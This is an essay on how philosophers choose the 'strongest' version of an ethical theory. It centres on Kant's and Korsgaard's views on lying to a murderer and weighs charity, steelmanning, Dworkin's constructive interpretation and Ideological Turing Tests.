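# Whose intuitions decide the strongest version of an ethical theory

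## What presenting the strongest version of an ethical theory involves

An ethical theory is a general account of which acts are right, which are wrong, and why. Utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics are two examples. Critics raise objections to a theory and later philosophers revise it to meet them, so after a century or two many versions share one name. Someone who wants to teach the theory, or to argue against it fairly, has to pick a version, and the usual advice is to pick the strongest. Choosing it requires judging which version is most plausible, and philosophers disagree about whose judgement to use.

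### Kant and Korsgaard on lying to a murderer

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant complained of a German philosopher for whom it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether the friend he was hunting had hidden in our house. Kant recognised himself in the description. In Kant's 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* he accepted the charge and defended the position. (The case usually goes by the name of "the murderer at the door", although, as Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, points out, neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door.)

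Constant held that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant rejects this, arguing that the householder must answer truthfully even if he cannot avoid saying yes or no. In Kant's view, a lie, however kind its motive, helps make people stop believing declarations in general, and every right founded on contract then loses its force. The liar therefore wrongs mankind even if he wrongs no one in particular. Kant adds that the liar is responsible for whatever follows. If the householder says that his friend is not in, but the friend has slipped out unnoticed and the murderer leaves and kills him outside, the householder may justly be accused of causing the death.

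Nearly two centuries later, Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, built a Kantian theory that permits the lie. She starts from the fact that Kant stated his supreme principle, the categorical imperative, in more than one formula. The best known is the universal-law test, which says to act only on a maxim (a plan of action with its purpose) that you could at the same time will as a law for everyone. Korsgaard reads this as a practical test of whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same circumstances did it. A false promise to get money fails, because if everyone short of cash made such promises, no one would believe them or lend. The lie to the murderer would still work, because a murderer who asks questions assumes that the householder does not know he is a murderer, and so he would believe the answer even if everyone lied to murderers.

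Kant's humanity formula is stricter. It requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard reads this as ruling out any action the other person could not possibly agree to. Nobody can agree to a deception that works only while they do not know of it, so under this formula every lie is wrong. Korsgaard's solution is a two-level theory modelled on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. The humanity formula sets the standard for ordinary life. When we are dealing with evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, but the universal-law test remains a limit in all circumstances. The householder may then lie, and she thinks that a person of good character will.

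Whether the best Kantianism forbids the lie or permits it depends partly on what "Kantianism" refers to. The exegetical version of a theory is the theory as its author stated it, interpreted from the texts and their context. A reconstructed version is the theory as a later interpreter, the reconstructor, has revised it to make it more defensible. The reconstructor may be a person or an AI. Korsgaard offers a reconstructed version, which she herself calls a modification of Kant's views. Karin Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, calls it a significant revision.

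The evidence favours including the absolute ban on lying in the exegetical version of Kant's theory. Kant told students in the 1770s that a lie could be a weapon of defence when silence was no escape, but Timmermann replies that the theory had changed by the 1790s. Kant first based the duty not to lie on a tacit social contract for exchanging information, which leaves room for exceptions, but later treated it as an absolute duty that speakers owe to themselves. In the *Introduction* to *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* (2025), Timmermann reviews attempts to discount Kant's essay. H. J. Paton attributed it to bad temper in old age. Allen Wood attributed Kant's severity about lying to a moralist's exaggeration to affect his audience. Timmermann notes that this would mean Kant was lying about lying. Neither explanation gives much reason to discount the position, since Kant also took it in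 the *Doctrine of Virtue* and in his lectures on education.

Texts can settle which version of the theory was Kant's but not which is better, and Korsgaard draws on intuitions to show that hers is an improvement. An intuition is a moral judgement, about a case or a principle, that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from a theory. Korsgaard reports that most people think we ought to lie to the murderer, not merely that we may. She also finds that the humanity formula gives implausible answers when other people misbehave, and that it seems grotesque for the householder to disclaim responsibility for the result. Matthew Bedke's *Moral Intuition* opens with a simple example, in which a doctor has a single dose of a life-saving drug and must choose between one patient who needs all of it and five others who need a fifth each. People tend to have an answer about whether the doctor may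 save the five before they have a theory.

Intuitions can also count against a reconstruction. In older versions of the story, the pursuer comes openly, with a drawn sword, and Korsgaard concedes in a note that her universal-law argument does not cover a murderer who announces his purpose. In that case, she says one can refuse to answer, or appeal to a right of self-defence if he extorts an answer by force. Timmermann asks why we should be free to lie to a duplicitous murderer but not to an honest one. The argument also covers cases one might want it to exclude. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find deserving recipients. Because he is also a deceiver, her account cannot show that lying to him for his money is impermissible, though she finds no moral reason to do it.

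Utilitarianism conflicts with different intuitions. In its plainest form, the theory is that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, or well-being, counting everyone's equally. No kind of act is wrong in itself. A utilitarian householder lies if the lie is likely to save the friend, and needs no second level to justify it. But Korsgaard cites the philosopher Bernard Williams for the complaint that no act is so mean or savage that it could never lead to the best outcome. One modern repair keeps the rule that we should bring about the best available outcome but ranks outcomes differently, so that, for instance, an outcome in which the agent has told a lie ranks low for that agent. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, philosophers have most often done this in the hope of avoiding utilitarianism's counterintuitive implications. Douglas Portmore, quoted in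 *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes the aim as keeping what is compelling about act-utilitarianism and avoiding what is problematic. That aim is sensible, but people do not all find the same things compelling.

### Charity and steelmanning

Two familiar rules of fair argument seem to offer a way to choose a version of a theory without relying on one's own morality. One is the principle of charity, which is to prefer whichever of two possible readings puts the author in a better light. Tom Stern (2016) gives an everyday example in *Some Third Thing*, an article about how philosophers read Nietzsche. When he suggested a meeting to a friend, the friend replied, "I'm sorry, I can make it." Stern guessed correctly that the friend meant "can't", because a typo was a kinder explanation than rudeness or confusion. He argues that in philosophy, looking for the better light often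 does not lead to the author's meaning, because people use the word "charity" for practices that differ in their unit, mode and strength.

The unit is the thing being interpreted. It can be a sentence with two possible meanings, or it can be a commitment, when the author has plainly written one thing in one place and the opposite in another and the interpreter wants to know which the author really held. The dispute over Kant is about a commitment. The 1797 essay is clear about what it requires of the householder, and the dispute is over whether to discount that requirement because of the early lectures or the deeper principles of the theory.

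The mode is the standard for what counts as the better light. Stern finds that the definitions in use disagree about this standard. Some interpreters look for truth, some for consistency, some for interest, and some for agreement with what they themselves already think. Suppose an accuser at a seventeenth-century witch trial testifies that a woman rode to a sabbath on a broom. An interpreter who prizes coherence will suppose that the accuser believed it, since belief in witches fitted the leading science and religion of the day, while one who prizes truth will suppose that the accuser did not, since there are no such witches. These standards also favour different readings of Kant. Consistency gives some support to the ban, which matches what Kant wrote about lying elsewhere and what the humanity formula implies on Korsgaard's own analysis. Agreement with what most readers already believe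 favours the reconstruction. Interest is harder to judge, though a Kant who permits the lie that nearly everyone permits is surely less provocative than one who forbids it.

The strength of interpretive charity is how far an interpreter will go to save an author from error. The German critic Lessing wrote that if he seemed to find a contradiction in a man like Aristotle, he would rather mistrust his own reason, but he did not extend this courtesy to everyone. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Trudy Govier describes Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett's five levels of charity, which range from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational. Govier, like Thagard and Nisbett, stops at the third level, which allows an interpreter to call people irrational only with an empirically justified account of what they are doing. If charity assumes only what is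 true of any minimally rational human, it cannot help an interpreter choose between two philosophical positions, because minimally rational humans hold both. Charity at its strongest has little to do with what anyone meant. Stern's example is Brian Leiter, who finds two incompatible theories of the will in Nietzsche and ascribes to him the one that current science supports best, while granting that the ascription might have to change if the science did. Stern compares this to betting on both horses in a two-horse race and then asking for all the money to count as a bet on the winner.

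Leiter's choice may still make for better philosophy, and Stern doesn't object to using old texts that way as long as the interpreter is explicit about it. But the result is a reconstruction, and it comes from the interpreter's choice of a unit, a mode and a strength, not from the principle of charity.

Steelmanning means stating and answering the best form of a position, even if its holders did not put it that way, so it makes no claim about what they meant. The word is recent (Word Spy's entry for *steel man* has examples from 2011 and 2012) and plays on "straw man", a version of an opponent's argument that is easy to refute. *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that a charitable reader must at some point admit that the author would never have thought of that, whereas for steelmanning it hardly matters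 what any particular person said. The post adds that the version to look for is the one that "hits closest to home for me".

The last two words make it plain that the standard isn't neutral, and Benny Smith is even franker in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Smith reports hearing someone describe steelmanning as responding to the argument that one "agrees with the most", rather than the usual "strongest" argument. Smith likes the modesty of this wording, since nobody is a perfect judge of the best argument for a claim and reasonable people disagree about it. The wording probably also more accurately describes what people do. If two people steelman Kant on lying, and one finds the ban noble while the other finds it monstrous, they are unlikely to produce the same version of his view. Govier warns that charity carries a similar danger, because with too much of it we find only our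 own views in what other people say.

### The argument in five steps

The suspicion behind these examples can be set out as an argument.

1. The strongest version of an ethical theory is the most plausible version that still counts as that theory.
2. People judge the plausibility of a moral claim partly by intuitions.
3. Intuitions differ on the very points that separate the versions.
4. So the ranking of the versions depends on whose intuitions one uses.
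5. A reconstructor who names no other standard uses its own.

A standard of strength here means the set of judgements someone uses to rank one version of a theory above another. Philosophers can dispute every step of the argument, but if it is sound, the phrase "the best Kantianism" is incomplete until someone specifies the standard.

Step 1 uses plausibility, one of Stern's modes, and a reader who cares more about consistency or interest can reject that choice. The version must also still count as the theory. A Kantianism revised until it satisfies everybody may not be Kant's in any useful sense, and readers have had this worry about Derek Parfit's revision of Kant. People who disagree about how much a theory can change and still count as the same theory will be choosing from different sets of versions.

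Step 2 is a fair description of what moral philosophers do. Bedke calls the use of intuitions the standard practice in developing moral theories, then asks whether it is the best one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* entry, also by Bedke, reports the common view that an intuition gives some support to its content, but leaves open what kind of support. Some philosophers think less of intuitions. David Lewis, quoted in the encyclopedia's entry on intuition, held that they are "simply opinions", as are our philosophical theories. *Revisionary Intuitionism* gives grounds for suspicion: natural selection would have made us feel that we must feed our children even if no such duty existed, and self-interest can bias a moral judgement without our noticing. Someone persuaded by this might rank versions of a theory only by formal virtues such as consistency, simplicity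 and definite verdicts, which can be assessed without first deciding which acts are right. Philosophers who do use intuitions seldom accept them unrevised. They aim at reflective equilibrium, which a thinker reaches by adjusting principles and considered judgements to each other until they cohere.

Even Kantians have never fully agreed about the murderer case, though one could object to step 3 that it is a poor example because hardly anyone sides with Kant. Samuel Johnson thought the lie permissible, and Timmermann judges that most Enlightenment thinkers took a similarly practical line in emergencies. One Kantian wrote anonymously, before Kant's essay appeared, that the householder must deny that the fugitive is in the room, and added that other Kantians maintained the opposite. The philosopher J. G. Fichte, writing independently of Kant's essay, thought the householder should tell the pursuer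 that he is owed no answer, urge him to give up his evil intention, and otherwise take the victim's side. Nisenbaum offers a qualified defence of that position today. People who agree about the case can also disagree about whether to amend the principle or to keep it despite the case because they find it so attractive.

Step 4 follows only if intuitions carry enough weight to settle how the versions rank, and part of the comparison doesn't depend on them. Alexander Pruss, in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues against Korsgaard that the universal-law formula does commit Kant to the ban on lying. If Pruss is right, her version loses its basis regardless of anyone's intuitions about lying to murderers, because his argument concerns what the formula implies. It is much less certain that such arguments could rank all the versions, since a theory can be consistent and still appalling.

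Step 5 looks the most vulnerable. Korsgaard appeals to what most people think rather than to her own reactions. Other reconstructors rely on the views of their profession. According to Stern, the Nietzsche scholar Nadeem Hussain supposes that charity puts pressure on interpreters to ascribe to Nietzsche whatever view is now dominant in philosophy. A reconstructor can therefore follow a borrowed standard without saying so. The reply is that somebody still chose which opinions to borrow and how far to follow them. With an AI, the question is partly empirical. Its default values, the moral judgements it expresses when nobody has asked it to take a particular standpoint, may or may not decide which version of Kant it calls the best.

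There are four main views about whose judgement should decide which version of a theory is strongest. One is that the reconstructor's own judgement should decide, because nobody can sincerely call a version strong if it does not seem strong to them. Another is that the theory's adherents should decide, and that the reconstructor should pass something like an Ideological Turing Test, which tests whether someone can state a view as clearly and persuasively as its adherents do. A third relies on widely shared judgements, or on those of experts, so that one person's leanings do not determine the ranking. The fourth is that nobody's judgement should decide, and that an honest presenter will describe the versions and their drawbacks without calling any of them the strongest.

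## The view that the reconstructor's own judgement should decide

People who hold this view take a strong version of a theory to be one that is hard to dismiss. A reconstructor who finds Kant's ban on lying absurd, but presents it as the best Kantianism because somebody else admires it, is passing on an opinion they cannot vouch for. Anyone who wants to find out whether a theory is true also has a practical reason to build the version they find most convincing, because refuting a weaker one teaches them very little.

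The philosopher Jonathan Adler gave a similar reason, which Govier quotes in *A New Approach to Charity*. Adler compared evaluating an argument to running a test. Stating the argument more strongly makes the test more severe, and so more likely to expose a fault. But the severity also depends partly on who is running the test. For example, Kant's universal-law test challenges only people who already feel that there is something wrong with making an exception of oneself.

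### Davidson and Grandy on understanding a stranger

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we cannot understand other people at all unless we assume that they are mostly right. He imagined a radical interpreter, who has to make sense of a speaker without using a dictionary or knowing what the speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that this interpreter is caught in a circle, because you need to know what the speaker believes to tell what the words mean, and what the words mean to tell what the speaker believes.

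Davidson started with an example from his teacher, W. V. Quine. A rabbit runs past and the speaker calls out "Gavagai!" The word might mean that there is a rabbit, or it might mean that there is a cat and the speaker has made a mistake. The interpreter assumes that the speaker believes what the interpreter would believe in the same situation, and so takes the remark to be about a rabbit. Further remarks test this guess, and the interpreter adjusts the meanings and the beliefs to fit each other until both are stable. An interpreter who refused to make the initial assumption would have nothing to adjust, which is why Davidson wrote that "charity is forced upon us". The speaker comes out as mostly right by the interpreter's standards because the interpreter has no other standards to use.

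Davidson's assumption is about the great mass of a speaker's beliefs rather than any particular one. This weakens the argument that every reader has to rely on their own beliefs to understand anyone, and that a reconstructor who reads Kant in the light of modern moral convictions is only doing so openly. The Stanford entry says that each particular attribution of a belief remains open to correction, even though the general principle does not. Davidson himself left room for "explicable error", by which he meant differences of opinion.

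A reader of Kant's essay on lying can conclude that he was badly wrong without any risk that his words will stop making sense, because the reader already agrees with him about thousands of other things. They agree that murderers kill people, that a man can hide in a house, and that a false answer can send a pursuer the wrong way. Because of this agreement, the reader knows that Kant is writing about lying.

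The kind of claim in dispute also matters. The assumption of agreement applies most directly to remarks about what is in plain view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. The further a belief is from such immediate causes, the more ways a sensible person could have reached a conclusion that the interpreter thinks false. A principle about lying is much further from them than a remark about a passing rabbit. According to the same entry, it is misleading to describe the interpreter as maximising agreement, because she should attribute a false belief to the speaker when what she knows of his history and psychology makes that more reasonable. We know a good deal about Kant, including what he wrote about lying elsewhere.

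Govier doubts that the argument should carry over to ordinary reading. When we read an argument in our own language, we understand nearly all the words, and at most a few points are unclear. She takes an example from Thagard and Nisbett. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. A translator could remove the contradiction, but Hegel apparently believed that motion was contradictory, and Thagard and Nisbett think that removing it would be a failure to take him seriously.

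Davidson's argument is also of limited use for ranking versions of a theory. A utilitarian and a strict Kantian share enough beliefs about rabbits, houses and murderers for either to understand Kant's essay. They could agree completely about what it means and still disagree about whether Korsgaard improved on it. Even if Davidson is right that interpreters need their own beliefs, this gives neither of them a reason to trust their own intuitions about lying.

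In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity, under which the interpreter attributes to speakers the beliefs and desires that the interpreter would have had in their circumstances, whether or not those beliefs are true. The principles of truth and humanity lead to the same reading of "Gavagai!" but to different readings of the accuser at the witch trial, because Grandy's interpreter can accept that someone of that time believed in the flight on the broom.

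Grandy's rule is better for working out what Kant thought. It helps a modern reader see how an intelligent man could conclude that a lie to a murderer wrongs mankind. But understanding how someone came to a belief doesn't make the belief more plausible, so the rule can't identify the strongest version of the theory. It also leaves open how much to include in the speaker's circumstances. If we considered only Kant's century and education, we might expect him to allow lies in emergencies, as Timmermann believes most Enlightenment thinkers did, but we would expect him to forbid them if we also included his conviction that truthfulness is a duty we owe to ourselves.

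### Dworkin on fit and the best light

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the reconstructor's own values an explicit place in interpretation. He held that a judge with a hard case should look for the principles that best justify the community's past legal decisions, a method he came to call constructive interpretation. In *Natural Law Revisited*, Dworkin (1982) explains this method by imagining a novel that several authors write in turn. Each author after the first must work out from the chapters so far what the book is about, and continue it so that it becomes the best single novel it can be.

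Suppose the chapters turn out to be the opening of *A Christmas Carol*. The next author is considering two readings of Scrooge, as a man wicked by nature or as a good man corrupted by capitalist society. The author first checks whether each reading fits. If what the text says about Scrooge's early life is incompatible with natural wickedness, the author must choose the second. If both readings fit equally well, the author picks the one that makes the better book, and Dworkin expects this to depend on whether the author thinks people like Scrooge really are born bad. The choice is harder when the more attractive reading fits slightly worse and requires treating a few incidents as mistakes. The author must then decide whether a more truthful picture of human nature is worth some flaws in the plot.

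Judges go through the same steps, with political morality in place of literary merit. Dworkin's main example is a group of cases in which people recovered damages for emotional harm after road accidents. One judge might explain the cases by the principle that people who were in the area of physical danger can recover. Another might say that anyone whose distress the driver could have foreseen can recover. A judge can set a rough threshold of fit and discard any reading that falls below it. He then chooses the remaining reading that best promotes the political ideals he thinks correct.

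The requirement of fit constrains people. Someone who thinks philosophical novels are greater than mysteries still can't read an Agatha Christie thriller as a philosophical novel about death, because too much of the book would look accidental. If the courts have always sided with manufacturers, a judge who believes in strong consumers' rights may have to admit that the law of his jurisdiction has rejected them.

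But Dworkin treats the threshold only as a rule of thumb, and says that a reading which is far superior in substance may be held to a less stringent test of fit. In Kant's case, this lets the reconstructor's intuitions affect which versions are eligible as well as which is best. Someone who is horrified by the ban on lying will think little is lost by treating the 1797 essay as a mistake, along with what Kant says in the *Doctrine of Virtue*. Someone who admires the ban will see these passages as central and conclude that Korsgaard's version fits badly.

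Hershovitz and Schaus (2024) apply the method to Dworkin's own writings in *Dworkin in His Best Light*. In *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Dworkin proposed that we stop thinking of law and morality as two separate systems. Many readers thought this departed from his earlier *Law's Empire*, but Dworkin thought it only supplemented that book. Hershovitz and Schaus agree with him, but they base their reading on the textual evidence, and they remark that authors aren't always right about the best reading of their work. So an author's testimony is evidence about fit, but a reconstructor may overrule it.

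The obvious objection to this view is that it lets a judge's own values decide the case. Dworkin discusses a sceptical form of the objection, which holds that there are as many best interpretations as interpreters, because people can say only that an interpretation seems best to them. He accepts that judges have different political moralities and that neither side can prove the other wrong, but he denies that this leaves no right answer. The sceptic could reach that conclusion by assuming that nothing is true unless someone could demonstrate it to every rational person, but nobody can demonstrate that assumption to every rational person either.

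Dworkin also thinks that anyone who claims two interpretations are tied has to argue for it. His example is whether Hamlet and Ophelia were lovers before the play begins. He believes there is no right answer because the play would be equally good either way, which is itself a judgement about what makes it valuable.

Dworkin's answer to the sceptic seems right, but one can worry about reconstructors without being a sceptic. There may well be a correct view about lying to murderers, and a reconstructor who is mistaken about it will sincerely choose the wrong version.

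Dworkin imagines an extreme case of this problem, a judge who believes that majority rule is tyranny and that courts should enforce only statutes passed by a two-thirds vote. In good faith, this judge sets the threshold of fit so low that he can dismiss every contrary precedent as a mistake. Dworkin concedes that his theory does not prevent this, but replies that rival theories do not either. A judge who tries only to follow convention must still decide what the conventions are, and when they do not settle a case, he relies on his own idea of a good society. We have to protect ourselves from bad judges by other means, such as the rules for appointing them, appealing against their decisions and removing them from office.

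This is a good reply to a critic who prefers some other theory of judging, but it is less reassuring about philosophy. Reviewers and rival scholars can correct some of a reconstructor's errors, as an appeal court corrects a judge's, but they can't help a student who has only one textbook. A philosopher can also present two versions of Kantianism and leave the choice open, while a court has to give the parties one answer.

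Dworkin's reason for respecting the past doesn't transfer easily either. He imagines a mother who sues for emotional harm after hearing by telephone that a careless driver has run down her son. Earlier courts have compensated relatives who saw such an accident. The judge thinks nobody should get damages of this kind, but can find no principled difference between seeing the accident and hearing of it. Dworkin says the mother should win, because a government that treats people as equals must apply its principles consistently to all of them. Nobody has a comparable right to a consistent Kantianism, so a reconstructor who stays close to Kant's text needs some other reason, such as wanting to be accurate about Kant.

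### Repairing an opponent's argument

In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Zack Davis defends steelmanning, the practice of improving other people's arguments, in reply to Rob Bensinger, who had called it a useful but niche skill. Davis writes as a "selfish seeker of truth". Rebutting a flawed criticism of Davis's ideas as it stands teaches Davis nothing, but repairing it first might expose a real weakness in them. Davis is equally happy for an opponent to fix one of Davis's own criticisms before answering it. Programmers often accept a colleague's suggested code change with changes of their own, and nobody thinks this needs a special name.

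On this account, the reconstructor doesn't first need to be able to reproduce an opponent's outlook. Davis admits to being unable to pass an Ideological Turing Test for Islam or extrasensory perception, but isn't much troubled by this, having strong reasons to doubt both and limited time. The essay ends by quoting Steven Kaas, who wrote in 2008 that people who want to produce truth will fix their opponents' arguments for them, and must then fight "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse".

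This is good advice for someone thinking through a question alone. The person repairing the argument is also the one whose beliefs are at stake, so it makes sense to aim for the version that person would find hardest to answer. A utilitarian who wonders whether to remain one should look for the version of Kantianism that comes closest to persuading a utilitarian, even if Kant would have rejected it.

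Davis does warn that people who think they are steelmanning may be constructing worse arguments than the ones they started with. The remedy is to make them try the Ideological Turing Test first. The comparison with programming makes this danger look smaller than it is in ethics. A bad change to a program often shows up when somebody runs it, but a moral philosopher checks a repair to a theory largely with the intuitions that suggested it. If a utilitarian removes the absolute ban on lying from Kant's ethics and finds the result more plausible, Kantianism may have improved, or it may only have become more like utilitarianism.

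Govier made a related objection to Adler. Once a critic has altered the premises, the evaluation shows whether the conclusion follows from the new premises, which may not be the ones the arguer gave. This needn't bother Davis, who wants to understand the world rather than other people's models of it. One commenter on the essay suggests that steelmanning is best for positions rather than for people, which seems about right. But Kantianism is a position that people hold, and another commenter warns that steelmanning often misleads us about what a person or group believes.

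### Edward's definition and his alternative

Edward (2022), in *An alternative to charitable interpretation, with H.L.A. Hart*, defines charity in terms of the interpreter's own beliefs. He sets aside Davidson's use of the term and considers only the advice that philosophers give about reading one another. Suppose two interpretations fit a text and its context equally well, and the interpreter has found no others that fit as well. If one of the two is less erroneous "given the interpreter's set of beliefs", then on Edward's definition the interpreter is charitable if and only if he or she prefers that one.

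It follows that a utilitarian and a Kantian could choose opposite readings of the same ambiguous passage and both be charitable. This is coherent, but it means that nobody can speak of the charitable reading of a passage without saying whose beliefs it depends on. Edward's charity also applies only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The evidence about Kant's view of lying is not, so this kind of charity doesn't justify saying that Kant permitted the lie. Korsgaard doesn't need that justification, because she says that she is modifying his views. A reconstructor who goes beyond the evidence, as she does, will have to justify the result as philosophy.

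Edward's alternative to charity is what he calls the simple-model technique, in which the critic replaces a complicated theory with a simplified version and responds to that. He illustrates it with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's discussion of Rawls's principle of equal liberty. On a simple reading, Rawls wants the law to give each adult as much equal freedom from interference as possible. On a more complicated reading, he means only certain basic liberties, and Hart has to work out which they are and what happens when they conflict. Hart objects to both readings that we sometimes restrict liberty to prevent other kinds of harm, such as the harm done by publications that grossly invade someone's privacy. He grants that the complicated reading escapes some older objections. Edward suggests that a harsher critic could work with the simple reading alone and ask Rawls to come back when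 he had solved its problems.

Criticising a toy version of a theory saves the critic from deciding which version is strongest, provided the objection defeats every version. But philosophers usually revise a theory to escape an objection. Williams's complaint about savage acts may not count against a utilitarianism that ranks outcomes partly by what the agent has done in them, and a critic who considered only the toy version would never find out. Edward himself doubts that students should make a habit of criticising toy versions, because their teachers couldn't tell whether they could explain anything more complicated.

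### Whether it is enough to acknowledge the standard

Reconstructors who rely on their own judgement should say so openly, and specifically enough to be useful to readers. Flowerree, in *Interpretation under Oppression*, argues that it makes no sense to call an interpretation the best without some axis of evaluation. A physicist and a psychologist could each give the best account of why a first date ended early, and the two accounts would have almost nothing in common. "This is the best Kantianism, in my opinion" tells readers very little. A more helpful statement would be "I rank Korsgaard's version above Kant's because I am sure that the householder is permitted to lie, and I would sooner give up the 1797 essay than that judgement." Readers who are less sure can then reverse the ranking.

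But people don't always know what has swayed them. Dworkin asks judges to adopt an approach because it seems right as a matter of political principle, not because they like the answer it gives in the case before them. He admits that this leaves much room for self-deception. Flowerree describes charity as egocentric, because I measure the other person against my own view of what is true, rational and good, when I may be the one who is ignorant or irrational. Flowerree is writing about how we judge one another's conduct in daily life, but reconstructors also start from their own views. According to Flowerree, other people can normally correct us by calling out our misjudgements, but this tends to fail when we have power over them.

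A teacher of beginners is in a mild version of that position. The students may know exactly which intuition decided the ranking and still be unable to question it, because they have seen only the top-ranked version. Acknowledging the intuition is probably enough for specialists, who already know the alternatives. Beginners also need to see the rejected version, stated in a way its adherents would accept. A reconstructor who finds that version absurd is badly placed to judge whether they would accept it.

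## The view that the theory's adherents should decide

On this view, a theory is well presented when the people who accept it recognise it as theirs and think it well put. If a utilitarian writes a textbook chapter on Kant, Kantians who read it should think they could hardly have done it better themselves, even if the utilitarian disagrees with all of it.

Letting a theory's adherents decide which version is strongest takes the decision away from someone who may find the theory absurd. A Kantian reader is also more likely than a utilitarian to notice when a repair has turned Kant's ethics into a kind of utilitarianism.

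### Mill and Skinner

John Stuart Mill thought that people who know only their own side of a question know little even of that. In *On Liberty* (1859) he says that a student must hear opposing arguments from people who believe them, defend them in earnest and do their utmost for them. It is not enough to hear them from his own teachers, in the teachers' words and accompanied by refutations. Mill reckoned that ninety-nine in a hundred educated people, including people who could argue fluently for their own opinions, had never put themselves in the mental position of those who thought differently.

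Mill's treatment of Kant is a good argument for the rule. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that Kant fails almost grotesquely to show any contradiction in everyone's adopting outrageously immoral rules, and shows only that nobody would choose the consequences. This turns the universal-law test into a utilitarian argument. Few Kantians would describe the test that way. On Korsgaard's practical reading, for instance, the test does not depend on whether the results would be bad.

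Mill wanted the student to hear the opposing view from someone who believes it, and to know it in its "most plausible and persuasive form". He evidently expected the believer to supply that form, but saw that there might be none to ask. If an important truth has no opponents left, he says, we must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate can invent. This practice came to be called steelmanning about a century and a half later.

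The historian Quentin Skinner argued in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969) that nobody can be said to have meant something that he could never be brought to accept as a correct description of what he meant. This gives authors something like a veto over interpretations of their work. Skinner was objecting to historians who find modern doctrines in old books. For example, Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer, remarked on the different roles of a ruler and a sovereign people, and later scholars debated his views on the separation of powers. Marsilius could not have accepted that description of his remarks, because the doctrine took shape long after his death.

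We usually have to guess what a dead author would have accepted. Kant, however, accepted Constant's description in print, though he could not remember where he had said it. Anyone who claims that Kant meant to permit the lie has to explain away that answer. Skinner's rule is about what an author meant, so it can rule out a version offered as exegesis but cannot rank reconstructions such as Korsgaard's. Skinner also allowed that an observer might explain someone's behaviour more fully or convincingly than the person could.

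### How an Ideological Turing Test works

The economist Bryan Caplan, a libertarian, proposed the Ideological Turing Test in 2011 to check Paul Krugman's claim that liberals could describe conservative views accurately but conservatives could not do the same for liberal ones. He borrowed the idea from Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which.

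In Caplan's version, he would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on which one was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as the judges. If the readers were only guessing, about one in six would pick the impostor, so the closer the vote comes to that figure, the better the impostor has done.

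Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, ran a written version the same year. Atheists and Christians each answered one set of questions as themselves and another as members of the other side, and readers tried to pick out the sincere answers. Scores need to be compared with how often readers believe genuine adherents, because readers sometimes doubt them too. For example, if readers believe 65% of the atheists posing as Christians, that is an excellent result when they believe 70% of the real Christians but a poor one when they believe 95%.

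The same method would work for ethics. A utilitarian and five Kantians could each explain what the householder should tell the murderer, and Kantian judges could try to pick out the utilitarian. The judges would probably identify a utilitarian who wrote that lying is wrong because it makes people less trusting overall, at least if they knew that Kant came to treat truthfulness as a duty we owe to ourselves.

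Caplan wanted to measure how well people can state opposing views, but his chat room measures whether the candidate blends in. The five genuine liberals are a random selection, and some may argue badly. An impostor might escape suspicion by repeating the right slogans, or attract it by arguing much better than the rest. A better test of how well someone has stated a theory would be to show its adherents several unsigned statements, including some by the theory's leading defenders, and ask which they would choose to represent them.

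### The case against steelmanning

Rob Bensinger, whose low opinion of steelmanning prompted Davis's defence of it, wants people to aim at passing each other's Ideological Turing Tests instead. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, says that they should be able to describe the other side's beliefs and reasoning correctly, but need not imitate its jargon.

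Bensinger mainly argues that what a person believes is a factual question. He thinks steelmanning and charity both tempt us to treat it as a matter of giving each side fair credit. Replacing someone's mistaken belief with a better one makes the mistake harder to notice and the person's behaviour harder to understand. A reader who knows only an improved Kant, who permits the lie, will be confused by the essay in which Kant forbids it.

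Bensinger thinks charity is worse than steelmanning, because a steelmanner at least admits to changing the argument. People who call for charity may want accuracy or friendliness, and often do not say which. He recommends practising the two separately. One of his exercises for getting better at passing someone's test is to concentrate on their less plausible claims. This seems especially useful in ethics, where the claims an outsider is most tempted to leave out are often the ones adherents think distinguish their theory from its rivals.

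Bensinger also collects statements by two people who have had their own arguments steelmanned. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that he tries to avoid straw-manning, steelmanning and nitpicking, and aims to understand and address the premises behind people's most important decisions. He added that he finds it very unsatisfying to engage with steelmanned versions of his own arguments, "which rarely resemble my actual views".

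Karnofsky is the best authority on what his views are, so we should believe him about whether the altered arguments resemble them. But his complaint does not show that the altered arguments were worse than his. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, goes further and says that a steelman is usually weaker than the original. This is plausible when the original comes from someone who has thought about the subject for years. An outsider who does not know the reasons behind a claim has to invent some, and these may be easier to refute.

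Yudkowsky makes an exception for people who are open about what they are doing. They can say which claim seems the nearest plausible one on their own assumptions. They can also accept a conclusion for their own reason and ask whether that is enough to move on, provided they are ready to hear that it is not enough because the exact argument matters later.

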